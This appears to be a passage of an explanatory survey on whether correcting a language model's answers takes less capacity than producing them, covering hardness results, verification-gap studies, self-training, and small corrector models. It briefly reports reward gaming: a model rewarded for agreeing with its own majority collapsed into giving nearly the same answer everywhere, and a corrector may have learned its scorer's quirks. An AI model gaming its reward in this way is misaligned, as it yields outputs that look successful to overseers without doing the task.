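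Many NP-hard problems remain NP-hard even when an optimal solution to a slightly different version of the problem is known. The usual proof reaches the full problem through a series of small changes. Suppose a fast program could always turn an optimal timetable into an optimal timetable for a slightly changed network. Planners could start with a network that has no trains, for which an empty timetable is optimal, then add one train or requirement at a time and run the program after each addition. After, say, 5,000 additions, they would have an optimal timetable for the full network. Running a fast program 5,000 times is still fast, so this method would solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, which is impossible unless P = NP.

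The argument proves that some repair in the chain must be hard. Most of the others may be easy.

*Hardness of SetCover Reoptimization* (Jansen, Mömke and Schumacher, 2025) uses a construction that shows why an old optimum can be useless. Suppose a city wants to place as few ambulance stations as possible while keeping every district within reach of one. This is an instance of SetCover, an NP-hard problem. If we add an imaginary site from which ambulances can reach every district, the optimal plan is to build only that station. Removing the site changes just one item on the list of possible sites, but it eliminates the entire plan and leaves the city with its original problem. Similarly, if a mathematical proof rests on a single false lemma, removing the lemma can leave the whole theorem still to be proved.

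Correcting a solution is easier when a good answer is enough and the best one isn't required. *Reoptimization of Path Vertex Cover Problem* (Kumar, Kumar and Rangan, 2019) studies networks in which the task is to remove as few points as possible so that no path of a given length remains. When two points are added to a network whose optimal solution is known, removing the old set plus both new points is a valid solution, at most two points larger than necessary. If the best solution has 20 points or more, this one is within 10% of it. Otherwise, a program can find the best solution by trying every set of fewer than 20 points.

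That last step is fast only in the sense that it takes polynomial time. The number of sets grows as a fixed power of the size of the network, but a network of 1,000 points already has more than 10⁴¹ sets of 20. For the similar case of adding one element to a SetCover problem, Jansen and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption, the power has to grow as the permitted error shrinks.

Kumar and colleagues also treat networks whose points have different weights. For paths of three points, the method they start from guarantees a solution with at most twice the minimum total weight. Using an old optimal solution lowers that factor to 1.5. Their program builds one solution by revising the old one and another largely from scratch, then keeps whichever has the lower total weight.

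Call the cost of the new optimum 1. Let F be a part of that optimum that blocks every path through the new points, and let f be its cost. The revised solution is the old one plus F and costs at most 1 + f. The other solution combines F with the factor-2 method's solution for the rest of the network, so it costs at most 2(1 − f) + f = 2 − f. Revising is better when f is small, and starting again when f is large. The worst case is f = 1/2, where both cost at most 1.5. The program doesn't know F in advance, but it can feasibly try all the candidates.

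The chain argument doesn't rule out such gains, because each repair has to start from an optimal solution, and an approximate repair doesn't provide one for the next repair.

How the two questions differ also matters. Burjons and colleagues study the problem of colouring the points of a network with as few colours as possible so that no two linked points match. The problem remains NP-hard even with optimal colourings for every version of the network that has one link deleted. But optimal colourings for two well-chosen versions with one link added are enough to solve it fast. An optimal colouring for a version with an extra link is always valid for the real network and uses at most one colour too many, whereas a colouring for a version with a missing link may not be valid.

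### Looking for something better nearby

A less ambitious corrector might look only for some improvement close to the draft. Marx (2008) proved in *Searching the k-change neighborhood for TSP is W[1]-hard* that this can be hard too. The travelling salesman problem (TSP) asks for the shortest round trip through n cities. Given a tour, the corrector must find a shorter one that replaces at most k of its links, if one exists. The number of steps needed to try every possibility grows roughly as n^k, which is 10³⁰ for 1,000 cities and 10 changes. Marx showed that, under a standard assumption, no method can keep k out of the exponent of n.

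For 3-SAT, it is easy to search for a solution within k flips without making k the exponent on the number of variables. At least one variable in a failed clause is wrong, so a program can try flipping each of the three in turn, then do the same with the next failed clause. This finds any solution within k flips after exploring about 3^k possibilities, or 59,049 for k = 10, however many variables there are. The method works because a failed clause narrows the search for an error to three variables. A tour that is too long has no failed part, so any of its links might need replacing, even if they all look reasonable.

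### What a transformer can do with several tries

All these correctors are ordinary programs. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, prove a result about transformers that answer a question several times and receive a score from a verifier after each attempt. They begin with K expert transformers, each suited to a different kind of task, and show how to combine them into a single network. In each round, this network selects one of the experts, writes that expert's answer and receives the score. One component of the network uses the scores so far to decide which expert to try next. After T rounds, the expected score falls short of the best possible by at most

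λ + reg(T).

Here λ is the shortfall of the best expert, and reg(T) is the loss from not yet knowing which expert is best. With a good selection rule, reg(T) shrinks towards zero over the rounds.

The theorem is about self-correction with a verifier, but the network it constructs never repairs a draft. The chosen expert answers from the question alone, because the construction hides the earlier attempts from it and carries over only their scores. The theorem also gives no reason to think that correcting needs less capacity than generating. The combined network is roughly K times as wide as a single expert because it contains all the experts, and Baihe Huang and colleagues remark that this is generally unavoidable. They prove that such a network exists for a simplified kind of transformer, but not that training would find it.

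The experiment is also less impressive than it first looks. Each question consisted of a small 3-SAT formula and a string of five letters, all a or b. The model had to copy the string if the formula had a solution and reverse it otherwise. Without feedback, models of four sizes all scored 63.19%. With a verifier's verdict on each attempt, the larger models came close to 100%.

A model that ignored the formula could do the same. In training, nine formulas out of ten had a solution, so copying was nearly always right. In the test, only half did. A random string of five letters reads the same backwards a quarter of the time, so a model that always copied would score 50% plus a quarter of the other 50%, or 62.5%. To reach 100% with a verifier, it would only have to reverse the string whenever the verifier rejected the copy. Even this seems to take some capacity, since size mattered only with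 feedback.

The same paper has a theorem on how much a perfect verifier reduces the number of attempts needed when a model simply answers many times. Let Δ be the probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. Choosing the most common answer takes on the order of 1/Δ² attempts, while using the verifier to choose takes on the order of 1/Δ. If the right answer has a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong one 1%, that is roughly 10,000 attempts against 100.

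### Worst cases and ordinary questions

NP-hardness concerns a problem's worst cases as its size grows without limit. A question put to a language model is one case of a fixed size, and it may well be easy. Existing programs solve most 3-SAT formulas with 100 variables almost instantly, although the guarantee is 4 × 10¹¹ steps. Route planners usually find very good tours by swapping two or three links at a time, despite Marx's theorem.

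The drafts in the hardness proofs are also contrived, such as a plan that depends on an imaginary ambulance station. A language model's drafts come from an attempt at the actual question, so they may be more useful than the worst case, though no theorem describes how their errors are distributed. If P ≠ NP, the hardness results rule out a fast corrector that works for every near-solution to such a problem, but a fast corrector could still fix a high proportion of drafts on the questions people ask.

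The positive theorems are stronger in one way, because they hold for every input. But each of them needs something exact: Freivalds' check, the linear rule, or a clause that has definitely failed. A program with a good set of tests comes fairly close, and so does a proof in a language that a computer can check. A summary or a biography has nothing comparable, so the theorems don't establish whether correcting one is easier for a language model than generating it.

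These results are even less informative about parameters. A few lines of code can multiply matrices of any size by the textbook method. The repair method of Gąsieniec and colleagues takes far fewer steps, but it is a longer program because it needs random groupings, fast polynomial multiplication and a majority vote.

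## Measurements of checking against producing

Freivalds' check works because multiplication follows exact rules. For most questions, a language model has no such check and has to rely on its own judgement of an answer. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how useful that judgement is.

Their measure is the formal version of the generation–verification gap. Let f be the generator and J(f) the average quality of its answers, which for questions with a definite answer is the share that are right. A verifier g scores each answer, and a rule w turns the score into a weight, such as 1 for a score of at least 8 out of 10 and 0 for anything lower. Multiplying the probability of each answer by its weight, and rescaling so that the total is 1, gives a new distribution f[w]. Then

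gap(f, g) = J(f[w]) − J(f).

Suppose a model answers a question ten times and gets four answers right. It then judges all ten and accepts five, of which three are right. Accuracy is 40% over all the answers and 60% over the accepted ones, a gap of 20 points. If only two of the five accepted answers had been right, the gap would have been zero, which is the average result of accepting answers at random.

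Subtracting a model's score for answering from its score for judging does not give the gap. In the example, the model judged seven of the ten answers correctly, accepting three right ones and rejecting four wrong ones. A stricter model that accepted one right answer and rejected the other nine would also have judged seven correctly, but its gap would be 60 points.

Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible on that question. In the first example, the relative gap is 20/60, or a third.

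### How the gap changes with size

They tested seven families of open models from 2023 and 2024, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. All were base models, which have learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. Each model answered every question 128 times and judged each answer once. In one method the model wrote a short justification and a score from 1 to 10. These are some of the results for that method on a standard set of school mathematics problems, with 8 as the pass mark:

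| Model | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 11.6% | 0.3 | 0.4% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 21.6% | 1.0 | 1.8% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 48.4% | 3.4 | 12.2% |
| Qwen 2, 0.5 billion | 26.2% | 0.6 | 1.6% |
| Qwen 2, 1.5 billion | 48.8% | 2.8 | 10.0% |
| Qwen 2, 7 billion | 76.4% | 2.0 | 13.7% |
| Qwen 2, 72 billion | 81.7% | 2.1 | 14.3% |

The gaps are small. No model gained as much as 4 points with this method, though a few gained nearly 8 with others. The gap in points doesn't grow steadily with model size, but the relative gap, which is the gain as a share of the possible gain, grows roughly with the logarithm of the computation used in training. This is partly because a better model leaves fewer wrong answers to remove, so the same gain in points is a larger share.

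Song and colleagues conclude that small models can't improve themselves by judging their own answers, but their results for the smallest Qwen 2 model depended on how they selected the answers. The model gained 4.6 points when they kept the answers it rated most likely to be correct, and lost 6.6 points when they applied a fixed cut-off to the same probabilities.

When the researchers paired different models, the gap grew with the size of the verifier and shrank with the size of the generator. A small model checking a large model's answers is therefore the least favourable pairing, and the researchers warn that it does not always give a positive gap.

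### Where the gap is missing

A task that is easy to check in theory may still be too hard for a particular model to check. Solving large Sudoku grids is NP-hard, while checking a finished grid only means looking for repeated numbers. Yet on 288 four-by-four puzzles, most models gained nothing from checking. The largest Qwen 2 model was the main exception, rising from 8.8% to 25.8%. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters lost 0.8 points. Song and colleagues suspect that models see plenty of marked mathematics in training but few checked Sudoku grids.

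On trivia questions no model gained even one point, although *The Future of Facts* (2026) disputes that facts have no gap.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found a similar division with 37 models and nine tasks. Checking helped more with mathematics, Sudoku and 3-SAT than with common sense, science or general knowledge, where it takes much the same knowledge as answering. (They also say that checking a matrix product offers no shortcut, which overlooks Freivalds' check, though the models may not have used it.)

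Newer models gained very little from judging their own answers. Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 and 73% by DeepSeek-R1 models, compared with 1–2% by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They suggest that a model that already checks its work while solving gains little from a second check. The models also accepted wrong answers too often when these resembled their own, so a verifier from another family usually helped more.

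Strong generators make errors that are harder to detect. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers. Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a weak generator, but only 17% of those from Qwen3 32B, a strong one. Weak generators often contradicted themselves, while strong ones tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

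A stronger verifier helps only partly. Zhou and colleagues averaged the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so guessing would score 50%. On hard mathematics problems, this average levelled off at about 65%, even for the most capable verifiers. When the generator was strong, GPT-4o (an OpenAI model from 2024) was hardly more useful as a verifier than the small Qwen2.5 7B, because neither helped much.

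These verifiers had no special training in checking, which can partly make up for a model's small size. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to judge its own mathematical solutions. Its accuracy in judging another model's solutions rose from 46% to 62%, slightly above the 60% of a model twice its size without this training. Training it to solve problems instead left that accuracy at 46%. The model trained only to check also became slightly better at solving than the one trained to solve, averaging 21.7% against 20.2% on six sets of problems.

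More computation also improves checking. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that verdicts become more accurate with finer scores, repeated checks and separate criteria. The size of the gap between checking and producing therefore depends partly on how much computation is used for checking.

### Training on the gap

A model can also learn from its own verdicts by answering many questions, training on the answers it accepts, and repeating the process. When Song and colleagues did this with four models on the school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all model sizes. The answers also became less varied. Given many attempts at each question, one of the models they examined became less likely to get at least one right, probably because it had settled on wrong answers that it couldn't recognise as wrong. This decline did not occur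 when they used the known answers instead of the model's verdicts.

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the process with two equations. They measure how uncertain the model is about its ordinary answers and about the answers it selects as best, and define the gap as the difference. In the simplest case, the first uncertainty falls at α times the gap and the second at β times the gap, with α larger than β. The gap then shrinks exponentially, and the uncertainty of ordinary answers falls in total by

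α/(α − β) × the initial gap.

With α = 3 and β = 1, the total fall is 1.5 times the initial gap, and a model that starts with no gap gains nothing. The curves fit the experiments well, but a model can have low uncertainty and still be wrong.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. At first it improved about as fast as a model trained on the true answers. But on one large set of problems, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. By the end it gave nearly the same answer to every question, which earns the full reward for agreement.

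He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases the training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

Results were better on a number puzzle where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can check an answer by doing the arithmetic, and training on its own verdicts kept improving it. Bingxiang He and colleagues think training can go further with rewards that don't depend on the model's own confidence. They see unlabelled text and the difference in difficulty between solving and checking as promising sources of such rewards. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) tries to preserve that difference in mathematical proof by improving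 the verifier and the generator in turn, using more computation for checking as proofs get harder to check.

### Turning a verifier into a corrector

A verifier can't write an answer, but it can be used to correct one if the generator can try again. If the verifier rejects a draft, the generator answers the question again from scratch, and this repeats until the verifier accepts an answer.

Let q be the probability that a fresh answer to this question is right, and suppose the verifier never errs. The expected number N of fresh answers satisfies N = 1 + (1 − q)N, because there is always one attempt and, with probability 1 − q, the process is back where it started. Hence

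N = 1/q.

If each answer has a probability q = 0.5 of being right, generating answers until one is right takes two attempts on average, and the chance that ten in a row are wrong is below 0.1%. If q = 0.001, it takes 1,000 attempts on average. The chance that none of the first 1,000 is right is 37%, and reaching a 99% chance of success requires about 4,600 attempts. If q is zero, the process never ends.

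A generator that scores 50% might be right half the time on every question, or always right on half the questions and never right on the others, and its overall accuracy does not show which. In the second case, resampling can't fix any wrong draft. Real generators fall somewhere in between. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) sampled 10,000 answers to each problem in a mathematics set and found that, for many problems, right answers appeared but were rare.

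Rare right answers are also where an imperfect verifier does most harm. Suppose it accepts a right answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability e. The share of accepted answers that are right is

s = qa / (qa + (1 − q)e).

If a verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right depends on q, the chance that an attempt is right. When q is 0.5, 95% of accepted answers are right, but when q is 0.001, only 2% are. In the second case, generating answers until the verifier accepts one takes about 20 attempts on average, instead of the 1,000 needed with a perfect verifier, and nearly always ends with a wrong answer. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) confirms the pattern with human markers, finding that the more attempts a problem had needed, the more often the accepted answer was wrong.

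Resampling cannot overcome the errors of an imperfect verifier. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the tests supplied with short programming tasks as a verifier, then ran a much larger set of tests on the programs that passed. Weaker models more often produced programs that passed the first tests but failed the second. As a result, some of them could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited resampling. When a faulty program carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

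Still, a verifier only has to accept right answers more often than wrong ones to be of some use. On a question with q strictly between 0 and 1, s is greater than q whenever a is greater than e. With q = 0.5, a = 0.9 and e = 0.3, s is 75%. The fix rate, (1 − e)s, is then 52.5%, and the break rate, (1 − a)(1 − s), is 2.5%. The break rate is low because the verifier rejects few right drafts, and most of their replacements are also right.

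A small verifier can improve a large generator's answers if its judgments are accurate enough. But it can only select from what the generator writes, and if each attempt has a chance q of being correct, the generator has to run about 1/q times even when the verifier is accurate. Trained correctors write their own repairs, so they could in principle succeed where q is zero, but they would have to supply what the generator lacks.

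### What a verdict leaves out

Correcting an answer isn't necessarily easier than producing one just because checking is, though people often reason that way. A verdict is one bit, right or wrong, while a correction has to contain whatever was missing. On a yes-or-no question, the verdict is enough to correct the answer, because rejecting "yes" gives "no". If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, as in some mathematics competitions, rejecting one candidate leaves 999 others.

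More detailed verdicts can greatly shorten the search. A lock with three dials of ten digits may take 1,000 attempts if it only opens or stays shut, but 30 are enough if each dial clicks at the right digit. A verifier that judges each step of a solution separately is a little like the clicking lock, but somebody still has to propose the steps, and the missing idea in a proof doesn't come from a short list like the ten digits on a dial.

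Verifiers often check an answer by solving the problem themselves and comparing results, as in the *S²R* experiments. Zhou and colleagues examined correct answers that verifiers had rejected and found that, on hard problems, 39% of these rejections contained a mistake in the verifier's own solution. A verifier that works this way has a replacement ready when it rejects a draft, but producing that replacement requires the ability to solve the problem.

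The measurements therefore support only part of the premise that a corrector can tell what to keep and what to change. Models can often tell right answers from wrong ones in mathematics and logic, though they do so least reliably when a small model judges a strong one. The measurements don't establish whether models can find the faulty step. The gap between checking and producing also provides no evidence that supplying a small correction takes less capacity than supplying a whole answer, because a verifier never supplies a correction.

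## Small models trained to correct larger ones

Experiments with trained correctors test together how well a small model finds errors, fixes them and leaves the rest alone. Most compare the large generator's score alone with the pair's score after correction. Even if the pair scores higher, the small model may not have needed the draft, because it has usually trained on thousands of examples of the task and the generator usually hasn't.

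The decisive test of whether the draft helps is to compare the corrector with a control model of the same size, trained on the same data to answer from the question alone. Suppose a generator scores 50 and correction raises this to 70. If the control scores 40, the draft helped the small model a lot. If the control scores 72, the small model does better without the draft, so running the generator wastes money.

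### What a draft adds to a small model

Vernikos and colleagues ran this control in 2023 on grammar correction and three other tasks. They used Google's T5-base, a model with 250 million parameters, to correct drafts from the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. The exception was English-to-German translation, where the drafts came from XGLM, which has 2.9 billion parameters. The scores measure agreement with human-written texts, on a different scale for each task.

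| Task | Large model alone | Small model, no drafts | Small model, one draft | Small model, five drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 59.9 | 59.4 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Translation | 17.3 | 23.3 | 24.5 | 25.2 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 35.1 | 45.3 | 44.8 | 45.6 |
| News summaries | 10.5 | 17.0 | 16.4 | 16.5 |

On grammar and translation, the corrector beat both the large model and the control. On restaurant descriptions, where the task is to turn a list of facts into a short text, correction added more than 10 points to PaLM's score, but nearly all of that improvement came from training. The control beat PaLM by almost as much without seeing its drafts, and the small models had trained on 35,000 examples, while PaLM was given only five.

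Seeing several candidates changes the task, since the corrector can combine the good parts of different drafts as well as repair one. On the restaurant descriptions, this made the difference between scoring slightly below the control and slightly above it. It also helped when the drafts came from an unfamiliar model. Vernikos and colleagues took the grammar corrector they had trained on drafts from the 62-billion-parameter PaLM and gave it drafts from two other sizes:

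| Size of PaLM | PaLM alone | Corrected, one draft | Corrected, five drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 48.6 | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| 62 billion | 59.9 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 540 billion | 65.4 | 63.6 | 65.2 |

The corrector greatly improved the smallest PaLM's score and slightly lowered the largest one's. With one draft, the corrected scores differ by only about 2 points, although the generators' own scores differ by almost 17. The final quality therefore depended much more on the corrector than on the draft. A test with different prompts supports this. The worst prompt lowered the 62-billion-parameter PaLM's score to 56.2, but after correction the score was 62.9, slightly higher than with the best prompt.

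A small model can still score far higher with a draft than it would on its own. When correcting summaries from Pegasus, a specialised summarising model, the corrector scored 23.8, compared with 17.0 for the control. But Pegasus alone scored 23.9, so the corrector had mainly learned to leave good summaries as they were. The result is good evidence that a small model can copy summaries it could not have written, but not that it can improve them.

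Larger correctors gain less from drafts. When Vernikos and colleagues repeated the grammar experiment with an 11-billion-parameter T5, the corrector's lead over the control shrank from 3 points to 0.5. At that size, the control was better at the task than PaLM, so the drafts could add little. The pairing works best when the generator is better than the small model in some respects and worse in others, for instance when it knows more but hasn't been trained on the task.

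### Correcting only what is wrong

In 2022, Welleck and colleagues trained GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, to correct short programs that solve arithmetic problems. They sampled many programs for each problem, ran them to see which gave the right answer, and paired wrong programs with right ones, so no one had to write corrections by hand. The training favoured pairs of similar programs so that the model learned to make small repairs. Adding the corrector's own attempts to the pool raised its score on a set of school mathematics problems from 17.6% to 24.0%.

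The corrector also raised GPT-3's accuracy on the school problems from 7.0% to 24.3%, though GPT-3 is over 100 times as large. For a later version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 45.0%, or to 45.9% if the corrector had trained on that model's own drafts.

However, in these tests the corrector saw only drafts that the experimenters knew were wrong. This oracle feedback kept it from damaging right answers. The rise from 36.8% to 45.0% means it fixed 13% of the wrong drafts. If it had seen every draft, breaking about 22% of the right ones would have cancelled that gain, and it broke about 35% of the right drafts from its original generator. On an easier set of problems, it raised the later GPT-3 from 84.9% to 90.9%. Breaking 7% of the right drafts there would have cancelled the gain, and it broke about 10% of those from its original generator. It may have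 broken fewer of GPT-3's right answers, but the results don't establish that it could have improved GPT-3's mathematics without being told which answers were wrong.

The original generator was also a GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters, so its score of 8.6%, compared with 21.3% after correction, is close to the same-size control. The corrector had also learned from the extra sampled programs, but this advantage probably doesn't explain the whole difference. When other researchers trained a GPT-Neo twice the size on programs it had sampled itself, its score rose only from 18.8% to 19.5%.

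The same method reduced offensive language, with GPT-2 Large as both the generator and the corrector. Without correction, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt would be toxic was 52.0%. Correction lowered it to 2.6%. Two methods that trained GPT-2 itself to avoid toxic text, with no second model, reached 4.4% and 3.5%. Training a model to write acceptable text therefore worked nearly as well as correcting its text afterwards.

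The toxicity corrector did work on larger models without an oracle. It rewrote every output from GPT-3 and lowered the toxicity figure from 0.182 to 0.025, about the level it reached with every other generator. However, the automatic scorer used in the test had also supplied the training signal, so the corrector may have learned some of the scorer's quirks.

### Aligner and its eleven generators

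In the best-known experiment, Ji and colleagues (2024) trained correctors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters, starting from Google's Gemma for the smallest and Meta's Llama 2 for the others. They trained each corrector once, on about 50,000 examples, and then used it to correct answers from 11 models, ranging from Alpaca 7B, an early open model with no safety training, to GPT-4. Four of the 11 had 7 billion parameters, so the 7B corrector was not smaller than every model it corrected.

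GPT-4 and paid annotators compared each original answer with its correction. The score is

(wins − losses) / (wins + losses + draws),

where a win means that the judges preferred the correction. A score of 28% doesn't mean that the answers became 28% better. If there are no draws, it means that the judges preferred the correction 64 times in 100 and the original 36 times. The table gives results for the 7B corrector. The last column is the change in reliability on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that test whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

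| Generator | Empathy | Dialogue | Harmlessness (two sets) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +27.7% | +6.2% | +25.8%, +28.0% | −1.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | +25.6% | +6.8% | +9.3%, +7.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude 2 | +90.4% | +10.4% | +30.3%, +42.1% | +2.0% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | +95.0% | +70.1% | +2.4%, +4.1% | +9.1% |
| Alpaca 7B | +99.4% | +78.7% | +47.0%, +70.7% | +11.8% |

The dialogue column, which Ji and colleagues label "reasoning", comes from a set of conversations and their summaries. The corrector improved GPT-4's tone and safety considerably and its dialogue slightly. It did not improve truthfulness, where it was unlikely to supply facts that GPT-4 lacked. GPT-4 also gained only 0.1% in mathematics and 1.9% in programming, while Llama 2 7B Chat gained 12.8% in mathematics.

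Extra parameters helped with some tasks more than others. On GPT-4's dialogue answers, the score rose from 2.3% with the 2B corrector to 9.7% with the 13B one. On harmlessness, the 2B corrector did slightly better than the 13B one. This fits the idea that making an answer safer takes little capacity, at least for a corrector trained on many examples of it.

The paper reports the 7B corrector's average gain in helpfulness as 68.9% in the abstract but 21.9% in the body. The 68.9% figure matches the average of the empathy and dialogue columns over all 11 generators, and mostly reflects answers that became more sympathetic. The 21.9% figure matches the average of the helpfulness scores on the two sets of harmful prompts.

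One example suggests what the judges were rewarding. A parent complained that a daughter had watched YouTube after being told not to. Alpaca's one-sentence draft recommended taking her tablet away. The 7B corrector first acknowledged the parent's anger, then advised an honest conversation and a way for the girl to earn the tablet back. It kept almost nothing from the draft and could probably have written this answer from the question alone. Only a comparison with a 7B model answering without the draft could show whether the draft helped.

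The corrector often expanded GPT-4's short refusals into longer ones with warnings and alternatives. It made GPT-4's answers about 60% longer on average, and human and model judges tend to prefer longer answers. Length can't fully explain the gains, though, since the corrector shortened the Llama 2 models' answers by about a quarter and their scores still rose. On AlpacaEval, a public ranking that adjusts for length, the 2B corrector raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate from 55.0% to 58.3%. A separate blind comparison by human judges gave results close to those from GPT-4 as judge.

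### Where the corrector's skill came from

GPT-4 wrote about 43% of the corrections in the training data, people wrote 27% and Llama 2 70B Chat wrote 7%. The small model therefore learned to imitate revisers that were at least as capable as most of the generators. That result is useful, but it differs from a small model working out for itself what is wrong with a large model's answer.

GPT-4 could also revise its own answers. Ji and colleagues compared the 7B corrector with a procedure in which the generator criticises and rewrites its draft:

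| Generator | Measure | Correcting itself | 7B corrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Helpfulness | +26.6% | +17.5% |
| GPT-4 | Harmlessness | +15.3% | +26.9% |
| Alpaca2 7B | Helpfulness | +30.1% | +36.6% |
| Alpaca2 7B | Harmlessness | +14.4% | +58.9% |

GPT-4 was better than the small model at making its own answers more helpful, but the small model was better at making GPT-4's answers less harmful, probably because it had trained on thousands of examples of the kind of safe answer the judges wanted. The small model was also cheaper to run than a second and third pass of GPT-4.

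In the closest thing to a same-size control, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca 7B on their data to answer directly, then compared it with the original Alpaca plus a corrector. The corrected answers led by only 0.4% on harmlessness but by 23.1% on helpfulness. So for a weak generator, direct training was enough to produce the gain in safety but not the gain in helpfulness. The comparison somewhat favors the corrector, because each corrected answer took two model runs and each direct answer took one.

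The GPT-4 experiment had no such control, which would have been a 7B model trained on the same corrected answers and given the same prompts without GPT-4's drafts. That model might have beaten GPT-4 by itself, particularly on harmlessness. Such a result would support training small models to handle dangerous requests, but not the idea that correcting takes less capacity than answering.

Ji and colleagues also compared corrected small models with larger uncorrected ones. Llama 2 7B Chat with a 7B corrector did better than Llama 2 13B Chat, which has nearly as many parameters as the pair. Llama 2 13B Chat with a 13B corrector did slightly worse than the 70B version. On these safety prompts, adding a second model was a better use of parameters than using a single larger one, up to a point. However, the correctors were trained on additional data that the larger chat models didn't have.

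### Correcting one sentence at a time

A corrector that sees only the finished answer has to redo everything that follows from an early mistake. With the sentence-by-sentence method of Lou and colleagues, the large model continues from the corrected text and writes most of the rest itself.

This helped in mathematics, where Aligner had done little for strong models. An 8B corrector raised the accuracy of Llama 3 70B Instruct by 3.5 points, or about 25 of the 700 test questions. A corrector as large as the generator added about as much after 15 rounds of correction (3.6 points) and slightly more after 20 (4.1 points). When the generator was Llama 3 8B Instruct, an 8B corrector added 11.3 points, a 2B corrector added 6.1, and even a 0.5B corrector helped somewhat.

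Lou and colleagues also trained whole-answer correctors on the same task. With Llama 3 70B Instruct as the generator, it took a 70B whole-answer corrector to match a 2B sentence-level one. A whole-answer corrector has to finish the solution after repairing it, so its own mathematical ability matters a great deal. A sentence-level corrector needs much less because it hands the work back to the generator, so the saving in parameters depends on using the large model again.

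These experiments did not include a small model trained to solve the problems alone, but they compared correction with other training on the same questions. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B Instruct on answers to those questions lowered its accuracy by 0.5 points, and another common training method raised it by 0.3. Sentence-level correction added 5.8 points, so exposure to the training questions is unlikely to explain the gain. The correctors again learned from much stronger models, since the revisions came from GPT-4 and two open models with 70 and 110 billion parameters. The training questions were also relatively easy, because they came from only the three lowest of the five difficulty levels.

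The results for helpfulness and harmlessness are less stable. With a 2B corrector and Llama 2 70B Chat, the abstract reports gains of 41.2% in helpfulness and 36.0% in harmlessness, measured as wins minus losses, as for Aligner. Both figures come from the setting with seven rounds of correction, which had the highest harmlessness score of the 11 settings tested. With three rounds, the gain in helpfulness was 76.1%, but the gain in harmlessness was only 9.7%. In six of the seven settings with fewer than seven rounds, the judges found the corrected answers more harmful than the originals. With ten rounds, the gain in helpfulness fell to 9.9%, which Lou and colleagues blame on wordiness. Anyone using the method would have to choose the number of rounds in advance.

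### Newer designs

Most of these correctors write a complete new answer. *Reviser* (Diab, 2026) compares this with editing the draft directly. Diab trained pairs of models, at 100 and 300 million parameters, on the same examples. One model in each pair moves a cursor through the draft, deleting and inserting tokens until it signals that it is finished. The other reads the draft and rewrites the whole text.

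On a set of sentences to correct, paraphrase or make more neutral, the cursor models scored 7.2 points higher than the rewriting models at the smaller size and 4.5 points higher at the larger one, with a third as many steps. Most of this lead came from the sentences to be made neutral, where the rewriting models changed more of what they should have kept. On these sentences, the cursor models scored 66.5 and 68.7 and the rewriting models 49.0 and 57.2, all below the 69.1 that a program would have scored by returning every sentence unchanged.

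The rewriting models were better than the cursor models at correcting grammar and at leaving finished sentences unchanged. When Diab gave the models sentences that already matched the desired result, the larger rewriting model left 48% unchanged and the larger cursor model 33%. Both figures are low, even though some of the instructions, such as a request to paraphrase, could justify another change.

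The same-size control is meaningless for this kind of editing, because the draft is part of the task itself. It would make sense for *Generate Then Correct* (2026), whose models list the opinions in a review, what each is about and whether it is favourable. Its corrector is as large as the generator and starts training from a copy of the generator's parameters. The corrector is meant to fix mistakes such as attaching an opinion to the wrong product feature, which are easier to notice once the whole list is visible. It is not meant to save parameters.

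A corrector can be much smaller if it can read the generator's internal state. *Safe Error Correction for Language Models* (2026) describes a module for Gemma 4 E2B, a Google model. The module has 34 million parameters, less than 1% of the 4.65 billion in the model's text part. It reads the model's final internal state and adjusts the scores of possible next tokens before the model picks one, rather than repairing a finished draft. It was trained on 83,400 pairs of questions and right answers, along with the wrong answers the unmodified model had given. The module is closer to a residual network than any of the text correctors are, because it adds a change to a result that the large model has already computed.

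## Experiments that separate finding an error from fixing it

A trained corrector's score doesn't show why it fails. If a small model doesn't fix a wrong answer, it may have judged the answer correct, looked for the error in the wrong place, or found the error but been unable to fix it. Researchers can distinguish these cases by telling the model that an answer is wrong, or which step is wrong, and seeing whether it can do the rest. If accuracy jumps, the model was having trouble with the part they supplied.

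### Telling the model when to stop

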